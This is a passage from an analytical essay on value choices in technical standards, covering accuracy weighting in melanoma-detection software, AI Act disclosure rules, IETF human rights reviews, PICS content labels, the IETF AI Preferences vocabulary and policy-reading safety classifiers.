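Under a rule that favours the most accurate system, B loses and A ties with the program that never finds anybody, because accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose instead that one miss is as bad as *w* false alarms. The harm from A is then 10*w* + 40 and the harm from B is 2*w* + 98, so B does less harm when *w* is above 7.25. Someone who would accept eight needless follow-up examinations to catch one more cancer should choose B, while someone who would accept only seven should choose A. Further testing of the two systems cannot settle which person is right.

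Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a weight of this kind, which they call U. They add that using any such weight makes a moral assumption, that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. Other metrics also contain weights, sometimes ones that nobody chose. "Balanced accuracy" averages the success rate among the sick and the success rate among the healthy. With 950 healthy people and 50 sick ones, it counts one miss the same as 19 false alarms, so B scores higher, 93% to 88%. Nobody decided that a missed cancer was 19 times as bad as a false alarm; the figure is just the ratio of healthy people to sick ones in the test.

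Balancing several metrics can hide the judgment further. The F-score combines the last two columns of the table into one number, and a parameter, β, sets how heavily finding the sick counts relative to avoiding false alarms. When β is 1, A scores higher. When β is 2, which sounds like a firm preference for catching cancers, A still scores higher, by 71% to 69%. B scores higher only once β passes about 2.24. According to the paper, someone who checks the provider's work later would struggle to infer the provider's values from β.

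The choice of test data can reverse the result even if neither system changes. If half the people tested were sick, as might happen in a specialist clinic, and both systems made errors on sick and healthy people at the same rates as before, A would be about 88% accurate and B about 93%. An overall score can also hide failures in smaller groups. Developers often try to give the test data the same mix of sexes, ethnic groups and ages as the full dataset, but matching every combination takes a lot of data. A test can therefore include the right share of women and the right share of black patients but too few black women to show how the system performs for them.

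Someone also has to choose the threshold. A minimum accuracy of 92% would keep B off the market and admit the program that always says "no". Comparing the software with a human still requires someone to decide whether that human is an average dermatologist or the best one. The right threshold also depends on the software's job. Software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up of high-risk patients should arguably outperform the dermatologist, while a lower score may be enough for software that only supplements visits to a family doctor.

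The paper works through one use case, melanoma detection, and does not measure how often providers choose badly. This case was chosen partly because experts' labels give each image an accepted answer, which makes scoring simpler than in many other tasks. Even here, technical facts cannot determine what level of accuracy is appropriate, so a committee that prescribes plain accuracy and a minimum score has built a value judgement into the standard. But technical facts can rule out some systems. One with 12 misses and 50 false alarms is worse than A however one weighs the two errors, so a standard could reject it in favour of A without choosing a value for *w*.

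### Requiring disclosure instead

A defender of neutral standards can reply that a standard can require providers to say which metric they used, why, and what the results were, without choosing the metric for them. The AI Act's documentation rules already require most of this. Providers must list their accuracy metrics, justify them, and report the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standard on accuracy to support this kind of procedure and leave the hard choices to providers.

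The reply answers the claim that any accuracy standard must favour A or B, because a disclosure standard admits both. But a disclosure standard also lets the provider choose *w*, the test data and the threshold. The provider will usually hear hospitals complain about false alarms before it learns of missed cancers. In most cases the Act also lets providers assess their own conformity, so no outsider has to examine these choices before the product goes on sale.

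The provider also gains some influence over the law. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when no published specification defines what is adequate, the provider's own documentation tends to define the legal requirement in practice, and the first court cases are likely to refer to it. The article cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning. The tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and no published standard set an acceptable error rate. Such a standard would have helped only if somebody had measured the errors and acted on them, but it would have given officials and families a limit to cite.

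In American hiring law, by contrast, the four-fifths threshold from the 1978 federal guidelines embeds a value, but a rejected applicant can hold an employer to it. An employer that writes its own definition of a fair test faces no such outside check. Just Security proposes asking whether a regulator can use a rule to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. A regulator cannot do that with a standard that requires only a metric and a justification.

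A more demanding form of disclosure does better. If the maker of System A publishes only "95% accurate", a hospital cannot work out how the system would affect its patients. If the maker must also report the numbers of misses and false alarms for each group and describe the people it tested, the hospital can apply its own value of *w* and see that B may suit it better. Standard-setters would still have to decide which errors and which groups to report, but that is a smaller value choice than setting *w* for everybody. Much of the choice of *w* would move from the maker to the hospital that treats the patients, though the patients themselves may never see the numbers.

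## The case for making the value choices openly

Someone always decides how many needless examinations are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, whether it is the committee that writes the accuracy standard, the firm that makes the software or the hospital that buys it. A third group of writers takes this for granted and cares mainly about whether outsiders can see the choice and hold someone responsible for it, though they disagree about who should be responsible.

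### Putting rights questions to engineers

Value choices could be made openly within the standards body itself. The IETF has a sister organisation for longer-term research, the Internet Research Task Force, where one group studies how protocols affect human rights. Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath wrote up its early work in *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280, 2017). They analysed old RFCs, interviewed IETF engineers and observed working groups, then linked rights to technical properties that engineers can check. Freedom of expression, for example, depends partly on connectivity and resistance to censorship.

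One of Ten Oever and Cath's cases is the Internet Protocol, which lets every network along a packet's route read its source and destination. This is a sensible way to deliver packets, but it also lets a government block traffic by address. Another case is the denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a website until it stops responding. Some activists defend these attacks as online sit-ins. Ten Oever and Cath opposed them, writing that the IETF should try to ensure that nobody can use its protocols in this way. Because they stated this judgment openly, people who disagree can find it and argue against it.

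Gurshabad Grover and ten Oever updated the method in *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (RFC 9620, 2024). The guidelines consist largely of questions for a protocol's authors. In paraphrase, they include:

- Does the protocol leave readable data that a network could use to treat some traffic worse than the rest?
- Does it have choke points that would suit a censor? When somebody restricts access to something, can users tell, and can they find out why?
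- Can people run it without a single point of control?
- Can it help an injured party obtain a remedy without disproportionately harming other people's rights, especially their privacy?

Reviewers can work through the list, interview experts or the people whom the protocol will affect, and trace what happens once companies implement it.

The question about remedies conflicts with the ones about anonymity, because a victim who wants justice may need to know who did the harm. The two RFCs tell engineers to balance the rights and document the effects, but do not rank the rights. Such a review would probably not have changed the IETF's refusal in 2000 to design a wiretap, but IETF leaders would have found it harder to present the refusal as mostly a matter of security and complexity.

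Supporters argue that rights groups should be involved while the design is still open, particularly in AI. The Ford Foundation's *Human Rights Are Not a Bug* notes that the IETF's decisions affect freedom of expression and access to information even though its norms are voluntary. Bruna Martins de Santos of the human rights organisation WITNESS argued at a panel in May 2026 that standards influence how companies interpret later laws (summarised in Digital Watch's *Internet Standards and Frontier Technologies*, 2026).

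*Requiem for a Dream* (Milton Mueller and Badiei, 2019) makes the main objection. It argues that human rights are "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment", and that efforts to secure them through protocol design oversimplify how technology and society affect each other.

RFC 8280 gives the example of status code 451, which a web server can return to tell a reader that it is withholding a page for legal reasons. The code makes censorship more visible in a country whose courts publish their orders, but a government that wants to hide a block can order the server to return the ordinary "not found" code instead. In either country, only a court or a legislature can restore access to the page.

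This is a good reason not to expect a protocol to secure a right, and ten Oever and Cath also say that no technology amounts to one. It is a weaker reason not to check whether a protocol could cause harm, because engineers can leave a wiretapping function out of a telephone switch even though they cannot provide the courts.

The reviews have a more serious problem with accountability. RFC 8280 and RFC 9620 are research documents, so no working group has to answer their questions, and a group that does answer them judges its own answers. Another speaker at the 2026 panel, Suncica Rosic, proposed testing any such process by asking who is in the loop, how participation is balanced and who has power over the decision. Rights review does fairly well on the first question, but it leaves power over the decision with the engineers who already had it. Participants at the same panel also complained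 that civil society groups already serve as tokens in AI governance.

### A level of risk that everyone can read

Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues for a broader AI standard that includes performance requirements, disclosures about training data, testing methods, protection against attacks, and a statement of acceptable risk. Even a model that is right 99.999% of the time will make about one mistake in every 100,000 uses, and a popular product will reach that number quickly. Reducing the error rate further costs money and slows innovation. Whoever releases the product therefore accepts some rate of failure, and Yoo wants the standard to state that rate.

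Yoo's wording leaves open who sets the rate. He writes that a standard must lay out "what the upstream provider regards as acceptable levels of risk", where the upstream provider is a firm whose model other firms build on. This could mean that the standard fixes one level for everybody, or only that each provider must publish its own. The second reading fits the essay better, since Yoo goes on to say that the people using a system must decide what risk they can accept and that providers owe them the information. But only the first reading would let an outsider fail a product for being too dangerous. Under the second, the standard would again require only disclosure, this time of risk instead of accuracy.

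For the level itself, Yoo borrows a benchmark from Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body. The Commission argues that regulators should compare an AI system's risk with the harm expected if nobody used the technology, rather than with zero risk. For example, they should judge self-driving software against "a competent, licensed human driver".

The Commission's rule and its example do not quite match. If the software stayed off the road, some of the people driving instead would be tired, drunk or unlicensed. Software could easily be safer than that mix of drivers but more dangerous than a competent driver. It would then meet the rule but not the standard in the example, so someone has to choose between them.

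Totals can also conceal who bears the risk. Suppose that on certain roads human drivers kill ten people per billion kilometres, eight inside cars and two on foot, and that the software would kill four inside cars and four on foot. Expected deaths fall from ten to eight, so the software passes, but the risk to pedestrians doubles. No road test can establish whether that is a fair exchange, but a group representing pedestrians could read the benchmark in a published standard and campaign against it. That would be much harder if each manufacturer kept its own threshold in an internal file.

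The objection is that a private committee would set the level. Yoo replies that adoption is voluntary, so users can choose among competing standards, and that the firm selling the final product bears most of the liability, so it has a strong reason to refuse bad components. These market pressures protect buyers, but pedestrians do not choose the standards used in other people's cars, and liability helps them only after an accident. Mueller and Yoo concede that private standards can suffer from a democratic deficit and industry capture, though they think better procedures can manage both.

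Yoo also expects each industry to have its own standards, because no single standard could cover cars, health care and criminal justice. That addresses Veale's complaint about a single rule for very different systems, but not his doubt that standards bodies can represent the public.

### Settings that each country fills in

A standard could instead specify what people may adjust and leave the adjusting to each jurisdiction. Ana Paula Gonzalez Torres and Timo Ali-Vehmas, of Aalto University in Finland, develop this idea of value-based configurability in *Governing Through Standards* (2024). They start from a problem with the AI Act. The Commission expects the standards that support the Act to respect EU values, yet the best technical standards are global, and many of the firms in the European committees are American or Chinese.

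They take much of their method from IEEE 7000-2021, an engineering standard on handling ethical concerns during design, which prescribes a process without telling anyone which values to hold. Their version has roughly four steps:

1. Countries agree on a minimum set of values that every configuration must respect.
2. Each jurisdiction draws outcomes from its own version of those values. In the EU, an outcome for a voting system might be that it upholds people's right to vote and to stand for election.
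3. Developers carry out listed tasks for each product, such as recording where people will use it, whom it affects and what assumptions lie behind each choice. The people affected help decide what the values require in that setting.
4. An assessor checks conformity either against the outcomes or against the tasks.

The two systems from the accuracy example can illustrate this abstract proposal. A has 10 misses and 40 false alarms, and B has 2 misses and 98 false alarms. Suppose a global standard fixes how to run the test and count errors, but leaves *w*, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, blank.

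| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Few dermatologists, so each false alarm delays a sick patient | Plenty of dermatologists |
| Value it enters for *w* | 5 | 10 |
| Harm from System A | 10 × 5 + 40 = 90 | 10 × 10 + 40 = 140 |
| Harm from System B | 2 × 5 + 98 = 108 | 2 × 10 + 98 = 118 |
| Preferred system | A | B |

The makers test their software once, and the two countries reach opposite decisions from the same results. In each country, a health ministry that voters can question makes the decision, without having to persuade the other country. An expert whom Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas quote from an earlier study takes a similar view of standards. He says they cannot state what is good or bad, but they can describe how transparent or fair a system is and how to measure it.

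However, the design of the blank field already settles many value choices. It accepts one number, so a country could not give young patients a heavier weight or record a refusal to trade deaths against waiting times. Hydra's designers had the same difficulty, and admitted that their mechanism was a policy with adjustable parameters. A committee would also have to decide what happens if a country leaves the field empty, as many would.

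The first step is weaker still. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas compare lists of official values from the United States, the EU and China, and suggest freedom, the rule of law and democracy as a possible common minimum. All three lists include freedom and the rule of law. Democracy is on the European and Chinese lists but, surprisingly, not on the American one. Politics in the three places gives reason to doubt that the shared words mean the same thing in each, and a minimum that each government can interpret as it likes excludes very little.

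Configuration also works badly when services cross borders, as the two authors recognise. They ask which values apply when a European organisation uses an AI service hosted in China or the United States, but do not answer the question. The answer is easy in the cancer example because the patient and the clinic are in the same country. It is harder for a chatbot with users everywhere, and in practice the provider may choose whichever setting is cheapest to run.

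### A body between lawmakers and engineers

Nottingham argues for keeping policy out of standards bodies, but he does not think the remaining choices should just be left to whoever uses the technology. He suggests a configuration layer, a new entity whose only job would be to say how people can meet a stated policy goal with existing technology. It would not set the policy goals or the technical specifications.

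He attaches several conditions. The lawmaker's intent must bind the new entity, and the technology must offer the relevant options. The lawmaker should host the discussion but open it widely, including to people who take part online and in their own time. The entity should work transparently and by near consensus, although the lawmaker may need the power to overrule objections.

His example is a forum that the European Commission was setting up when he wrote in September 2025 to support NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services. Detailed rules under that law require cloud providers, online marketplaces, search engines and others to move to modern network and email protocols and follow good practice in securing domain names and internet routing, but they do not name the protocols. A recital in the European Commission (2024) regulation calls for a forum to identify the best available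 standards and ways of deploying them.

The idea is older than the law. According to slides by a forum participant, DFN's *Wie ich die Welt verbessern wollte* (2026), Dutch and German agencies founded an informal group of national security authorities in 2016, ten years before the forum, to promote modern email security. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told the group to get in touch once its members agreed, and said it would then make the result the EU standard.

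Its progress since then has been slow but real:

- In May 2025 two Commission officials presented a draft plan to European network operators. Martin and Milenkovic (2025), in *Multi-stakeholder Forum on Internet Standards Deployment*, proposed four workstreams, on network protocols, email, domain names and routing, with final guidelines by the second quarter of 2027.
- In November 2025 the European Commission (2025) called for participants, with a first meeting planned for 21–22 January 2026 and results due within two years. That moved the likely finish to around the start of 2028.
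- By April 2026 the forum had met. A Dutch platform that promotes internet standards, posting as internet_nl, listed a talk on the highlights of its meetings.

The forum does not appear to have published any guidance yet, so nobody can say whether it works. Its known design fits Nottingham's conditions fairly well. The Commission hosts it, applications stay open for as long as it runs, and it cannot invent protocols. But its conclusions carry less weight than he implied when he wrote that it would "make those decisions". Under the recital, the guidance does not change firms' legal duties, so a company can ignore it and try to comply in another way.

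The forum is also an easy test, since hardly anyone opposes secure email in principle. People disagree about who pays and by when. sys4 (2026), a German IT firm that sent three experts, expected some companies to object "for economic reasons", as it said they had done for more than ten years. Setting the deadlines comes closest to a real value choice, because a late date leaves customers exposed for longer and an early one may hurt small providers. The officials' draft list of potential members included telecoms firms, equipment makers, public authorities and several technical communities, but no consumer group.

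Guidance may not change much without financial incentives. At the 2026 panel Digital Watch reported on, Peter Thomassen, who sits on a security committee of the body that coordinates domain names, said that overall use of DNSSEC, a system for signing domain-name records, was below 10%. Use reaches roughly 50 to 70% under the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss domains, whose registries offer discounts for it.

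Copying the model for AI would raise a harder problem. The NIS2 rules specify fairly precisely what lawmakers want from the forum. The AI Act's accuracy requirement is so vague that a configuration body would have to choose *w* itself. It would in effect be making policy, though at least in a venue that the Commission controls, with published terms of reference. Nottingham's condition that the options must already exist is just as demanding. The IETF's telephone protocol, for example, contained no wiretapping function for such a body to configure. A separate body can therefore choose among a standard's settings, but engineers still decide which settings it has.

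### What each answer predicts

Each of the four answers implies something that a reader can look for in a real standard.

If rights review works, reviewers' objections should change some part of the mechanism between drafts. A draft that gains a paragraph about privacy but keeps the same format would support Mueller and Badiei's view.

If a standard sets the acceptable level of risk, two firms with the same product should get the same verdict, and an auditor should be able to fail a firm for not meeting a threshold that the firm did not choose. Where firms write their own thresholds, they choose the level of risk themselves, even if the standard's title suggests otherwise.

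Configurable standards should lead places with different values to choose visibly different settings. It counts against the approach if nearly everyone keeps the defaults, or if users have reasonable preferences that no setting can express.

A configuration layer should move the political argument away from the engineers. A named body should explain its decisions in public, and the technical committee should find it easier to agree once that body exists. If the committee remains deadlocked over the same dispute, or if the body's decisions depend on options that a handful of firms built into the technology, the layer has done little to separate value choices from technical ones.

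## Can a mechanism be written without deciding the policy? Content labels and safety classifiers

In the 1990s, engineers at the W3C built a web filtering system that did not specify what anyone should filter. An IETF working group is now writing a similar system for preferences about AI, and OpenAI has released a safety classifier that enforces whatever rules its user writes. The division between mechanism and policy differs in each case because the W3C left the categories open, the IETF group is trying to agree on a few, and OpenAI's classifier has none built in.

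### PICS and its critics

The W3C began work on the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) in 1995, when the US Congress was considering criminal penalties for showing indecent material to minors online. Congress passed such a law, the Communications Decency Act, in February 1996, and the W3C recommended PICS that October. The designers of PICS hoped it would let parents screen what their children saw without the government banning anything.

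PICS splits filtering into three jobs. Someone publishes a rating vocabulary, a file that lists the scales on which people can rate pages. The same person or someone else uses that vocabulary to label pages. Filtering software then compares the labels with the settings of whoever controls the filter. The W3C specified the formats of the file and the labels, and how software should request labels. A publisher could label its own pages, and a church or a teachers' group could label other people's pages and supply the labels from its own server.

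The best-known vocabulary, RSACi, came from a body that the American software industry had set up to rate computer games. It rated violence, nudity, sex and language from 0 to 4, so a parent who set the violence limit at 1 would block a page rated 3 for violence. It had no rating for gambling, so a parent who worried about that had to find another vocabulary or persuade someone to write one.

Paul Resnick and James Miller, two of the designers, defended this arrangement in *PICS: Internet Access Controls Without Censorship* (1996). They argued that no single restriction on publishing could suit everybody, because children, values and circumstances differ. They compared the format to a rule that sets where a label goes on a package and in what font, but not what the label says. They counted governments among the possible users, since a country might want to keep out material that is legal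 elsewhere.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig objected to the generality of PICS in *Tyranny in the Infrastructure* (*Wired*, July 1997). A filter can run on a child's computer, but also on an employer's network, at an internet provider or at a national gateway, and the people whose access it filters may never learn that a page exists. In *What Things Regulate Speech* (1998), he argued that a narrow law on material harmful to minors would do less damage to free speech than a universal filter, because such a law covers only the material it names and people can challenge it in court.

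The two sides agreed about what the format could do. By the measure set out earlier, PICS was neutral over a wide range of labelling policies. Lessig in effect added another policy to the set, which was that nobody between a publisher and a reader should filter anything. PICS made every kind of filtering easier and did nothing to support that policy. The W3C could have avoided this only by not building PICS.

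Resnick saw a different weakness, and warned in a 1997 article for *Scientific American* that a widely adopted vocabulary would encourage lazy decisions. Parents who disagree with the film ratings use them anyway, because judging each film is too much work. Microsoft made the lazy decision easy by installing RSACi with Internet Explorer 3. Once a parent switched the filter on, it blocked every unlabelled page unless the parent changed that setting too. PICS required neither the bundled vocabulary nor the default blocking, and the blocking most affected small publishers who had never heard of labels.

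PICS faded because too few people labelled their pages. With most pages unlabelled, a filter could either block most of the web or let unlabelled pages through and offer little protection. The Supreme Court removed one reason to label in June 1997, when it struck down the indecency rules of the Communications Decency Act. Commercial filters relied on their makers' own lists of sites and keywords. The W3C recommended a replacement for PICS in 2009, and the organisation that had taken over RSACi ended its labelling work in 2010.

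Lessig's warning about PICS was never properly tested. Filtering did move into networks and national gateways, as he feared, but the governments that censored the web mostly blocked addresses and keywords, which did not require labels.

### What the AI preferences group decides

An open vocabulary is a burden for everyone, since software has to learn each new set of categories. The IETF's AI Preferences working group is instead trying to write one short vocabulary for all websites. It began work in January 2025, chaired by Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan. Under its charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the group is to produce a vocabulary, a way of attaching preferences to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting statements. The charter excludes technical enforcement, the authentication of crawlers (programs that collect web pages), registries of preferences, and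 audits of AI training.

Websites already use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Those instructions cover fetching, whereas an AI preference covers how a page is used afterwards. A site can state its preference in robots.txt, in the header its server sends with each page, or in a file's metadata.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) gives a short notation for these statements. The line `train-ai=n, search=y` refuses AI training and permits search. Software that reads it marks each category as allowed, disallowed or unknown, and any category the site leaves out is unknown. When two statements about the same item conflict, some tie-break is needed, and the one chosen favours whoever wants to withhold the item, because the refusal normally wins. For example, if a photographer permits training on a picture and the site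 that hosts it refuses, the picture counts as refused.

The draft lets whoever receives a preference decide whether to follow it. Martin Thomson, a Mozilla engineer who co-edits the draft, explains in *aipref update* that sites cannot perfectly foresee how people will use their content, and that accessibility, research or archiving may be good reasons to override a refusal. He also admits that compliance is harder to check than with robots.txt, because a site can catch a crawler that requests a forbidden page but has no obvious way to see what a company did with a page it was free to fetch.

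The group defines the terms and leaves compliance to others, but its definitions may carry legal weight, so the mechanism may not be cleanly separate from policy. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose AI models commits its signatories, who include most of the largest American and European developers, to follow the machine-readable preferences that sites express. According to Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, the drafting of that code helped prompt the IETF's work. Participants therefore argued over the definitions as if they were drafting a law.

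### The boundary around AI use

The first big dispute was over what a trained AI system does with a page, for example when a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question. In the mid-2025 draft, "AI use" meant giving an asset to a trained model as input. The other categories were AI training, generative AI training, search, and automated processing, which covered everything.

Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) records the arguments for and against the AI-use category. The vocabulary grew out of Open Future's own proposal. Supporters wanted the category because publishers expected such uses to be central to new business models. Opponents thought it far too broad, since almost any software may soon contain some AI. A site could then object to a blind reader's captioning tool or to a program that reformats a page. They also doubted that the preferences would remain voluntary,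 because a legislator could make them compulsory later.

The editors tried to address this worry by lengthening the disclaimers and adding examples of who might reasonably ignore a refusal, such as a library preserving old websites or a site scanning its users' uploads for harmful content. Open Future reports that the additions had no noticeable effect on the opposition. Open Future considered the legal fear overstated, because the relevant part of the EU code covers only training, but it accepted that the AI-use category was hard to define. In August 2025 the chairs saw no path to consensus and told the editors to remove the category.

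In September the group asked its members for final objections to the rest, a step known as a last call, and several participants raised fundamental ones. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains the most important one, which is that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Refusing AI is like refusing the Python programming language, and search engines use AI throughout. The group decided to define categories by what a system produces, leaving developers free to choose their tools.

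At a meeting in Zürich it arrived at three proposed categories:

- Foundation model production: using an asset to train or fine-tune a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks.
- AI output: using an asset in an AI-based system to produce something that the system's users see.
- Search: AI output that links to the source and shows only word-for-word excerpts.

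Much of the new approach came from a proposal by Microsoft, which runs the Bing search engine. As Thomson describes it, the proposal restricted only what a system displays, not its internal processing. Search providers argued that they could not guarantee to rank a page properly if they had to leave it out of any stage of processing. They also had an obvious interest in a rule that let them train and run models on every page as long as they controlled what they displayed. Publishers gained a way to refuse summaries, but no say over how providers processed their pages internally.

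The compromise did not last. According to IETF minutes (2026), by March 2026 participants had criticised the AI-output category and the group had removed many of the contentious terms. The chairs wanted to finish a "Minimum Viable Product". Some participants feared that sites that refused AI training would disappear from search results, and thought this showed an imbalance of power.

### Training, search and the public interest

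With the AI use category gone, debate turned to how to define the two that remained. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a dispute over whether "training" should cover simple models, such as spam filters and detectors of child abuse images. One option covered only models designed to generate content or capable of it. Critics warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for some other purpose and later uses it to generate text. In a poll, the room strongly favoured a broader definition covering AI models in general.

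Keller and Thomson's August draft took a middle course. Its training category covers changes to the learned parameters of a model "that is used to generate synthetic content". This excludes a spam filter but seems to include a model built for another purpose and later turned into a chatbot, because the definition depends on how the model is used. That answers the critics fairly well, although nobody can know, when a crawler collects a page, how people will use the model years later.

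The April meeting voted by about three to one to remove the word "verbatim" from the rule about search excerpts. Supporters wanted to allow translation and text-to-speech, while others warned that the change would blur the difference between an excerpt and a summary. The August draft lets search engines make "non-substantive" changes for accessibility but excludes summaries. It also lets them train models on a page whose owner has refused training, if they use those models and their outputs only for search. A participant in April had asked for that limit, fearing that search companies would use search as a pretext for training general models. Outsiders would find it very hard to verify that a company was complying.

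The exceptions for libraries and researchers were also disputed. Some participants wanted to keep a list of good reasons to ignore a preference, because cautious institutions such as universities would otherwise be afraid to act. Others replied that making exceptions was a policy matter beyond the charter, or that the text relied too heavily on American copyright law. Most participants thought the document should remain strictly neutral. The August draft has no such list. Leaving it out hurts small archives more than large AI companies, because a small archive may obey every refusal, while a large company can ask its lawyers when it may override one.

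The digital rights lawyer Noble (2026) raises the same concern outside the working group in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Noble argues that journalists, researchers and watchdogs depend on automated access to public pages and stand to lose if site owners gain control over every later use of a page. Publishers reply that they pay to produce and serve those pages. At the April meeting, advocates of a new category for AI answers cited data showing that AI crawling was replacing search traffic, which hurt small publishers most. They also complained of "Frankenstein recipes" that AI systems had assembled from several cooks' work and credited to the wrong cook.

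Thomson raises a harder problem about the broadest preference, a refusal of all automated use. Critics call it too blunt, but he replies that nobody can tell site owners they may not hold it. He suggests that the group might include a broad category and leave its effect to the law. Leaving it out would also involve the group in the dispute, because site owners would then have no standard way to express that preference for a court to recognise.

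Every draft since August 2025 has been narrower in scope than earlier drafts aimed to be. The August 2026 draft carries a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" in whole or in part. The group originally planned to finish in August 2025. The IETF moved the deadline to August 2026, and the work was still unfinished then.

### A newspaper that wants links but no summaries

Suppose a newspaper earns its money from visitors. It wants search engines to list its articles with a link and a short extract, but not to answer readers' questions with an AI summary of its reporting. It does not object to research tools or translation. Whether it can express these preferences depends on which version of the vocabulary it uses.

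| Version | What the newspaper could write | Would it refuse summaries? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 draft, with "AI use" | Refuse AI use, allow search | Unclear. A summary with links might count as AI use or as search |
| Mid-August 2025 draft, without "AI use" | Refuse automated processing, allow search | Yes, because search no longer covered summaries, but it would refuse research tools and translation too |
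| October 2025 proposal | Refuse AI output, allow search | Yes, because search covered only links and word-for-word excerpts |
| August 2026 draft | Allow search | No. Summaries fall outside both remaining categories |

One sentence left the July draft unclear about whether AI summaries counted as search. It defined search as using assets in a search application "that directs users to the location" of the original, and a page with an AI summary above its links does that. By mid-August the editors had added a longer definition that put summaries outside search. That definition and the AI-use category would together have given the newspaper roughly what it wanted, but the chairs had the category removed. The newspaper could then refuse summaries only by refusing every automated use except search.

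The October proposal worked best for this newspaper, though it might have blocked AI translation tools. It worked less well for a search company that regards summaries as part of modern search, and some critics said that defining search as links and excerpts misrepresented what search services now offer.

Under the August 2026 draft, the newspaper can write `train-ai=n, search=y`, but this does not state a preference about summaries. Refusing training does not rule them out, because a system can fetch an article and summarise it without changing the model's learned parameters. The newspaper's preference about summaries is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on how software should treat an unknown preference. One search engine could treat it as permission and another as refusal, and both would be following the draft. In the terms used earlier, the newspaper's policy has an infinite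 cost, so the vocabulary is not neutral over any set of policies that includes that policy.

That gap may close. At the end of October 2026, *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), from the Japanese AI search blog AI観測ラボ, described a vocabulary that separates training, search and AI answers, which would let the newspaper refuse AI answers but allow search. Cooper wrote a few days later that the group was still arguing over the definition of AI use.

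### Who decided in the meantime

While the group argued, a regulator and Google settled part of the newspaper's problem. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that by June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, had imposed a binding requirement on Google to give websites an opt-out. Google responded with a switch in Search Console, its free service for website owners. According to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*, the switch keeps a site out of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google says that using it does not lower the site's ranking in ordinary results. Google planned to try the switch with a few British sites before offering it worldwide.

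A regulator made the choice between publishers and Google, which is consistent with Nottingham's arguments for leaving policy to policymakers. But Google, the regulated firm, supplied the mechanism. The switch works only at Google, so a newspaper that wants the same result elsewhere must look for whatever each company provides.

Companies moved ahead of the standard on training. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a proposal by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* reuses the existing robots.txt format. A site names a purpose, AI training, instead of a crawler, and lists the paths where it permits or refuses that use. Until now, a site that wanted to refuse training had to add a separate rule for each of a growing number of crawlers. The new signal covers them all in a few lines.

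Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start honouring the shared signal on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. Microsoft is also retiring its older opt-out, so sites that rely on it lose their protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. At Google, refusing training will also keep a site out of answers in which Gemini, Google's AI model, cites web pages. A news site therefore cannot use the shared signal to refuse training and still be cited in Gemini. Google added this restriction itself, since the vocabulary's definition of training does not cover citation.

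Kelley's proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft. Cooper, a former IETF chair, thinks this may not matter, because sites will adopt a signal that the largest companies honour. She points out that two of the four companies run nearly all of web search, yet the signal has no counterpart for search. She adds that the draft vocabulary already contained a definition the companies could have used to give publishers a simple way to allow search but refuse training.

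The omission may have an innocent explanation, since the group had come closer to agreement on training than on search. But it also benefits companies that offer summaries. A refusal of training removes some pages from an enormous supply, whereas a refusal of summaries would affect a product that competes with publishers for readers' attention. The evidence does not show that anyone planned the omission.

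Participants in the working group have little room to pursue that question there. On 25 November 2026, five days after the IETF's San Francisco meeting closed, the group's chairs wrote to its members about competition law. In *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* (Nottingham, 2026), they directed such concerns to the IETF's lawyers and said they would treat sustained argument about them as out of scope and disruptive, because the group was not a venue for "debating market structure". The chairs are right that engineers cannot judge a competition case. But supporters of a summary category argue for it partly because a few firms control both search and the summaries that replace it, so the rule keeps one of their main arguments out of the group that will decide on the category.

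### Classifiers that read the policy

Both the labels and the preference signals require people to fit what they want into categories that somebody else wrote. A recent kind of safety classifier removes that step. A safety classifier is a program that decides whether content, such as a message to a chatbot, breaks a rule. Developers usually train one on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a single policy, so the policy is implicit in the labels, and changing it means labelling new examples and training again.

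Meta loosened this arrangement in December 2023 with Llama Guard, a classifier that receives its list of harm categories along with the content, so users can edit the list. OpenAI went further in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, released in two sizes that anyone can download. The user supplies an item to judge and a policy in ordinary language, which they can edit to change the rules. The model reasons through the policy and returns a verdict with an explanation. OpenAI's guide recommends a policy of a few hundred words, with definitions and examples of borderline cases.

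This comes closer to a pure mechanism than PICS did. With the same classifier, a forum for car mechanics can ban off-topic posts and a children's game can ban requests for home addresses, and neither has to ask a committee for a new category. A newspaper that wanted links but no summaries could write that rule in a sentence.

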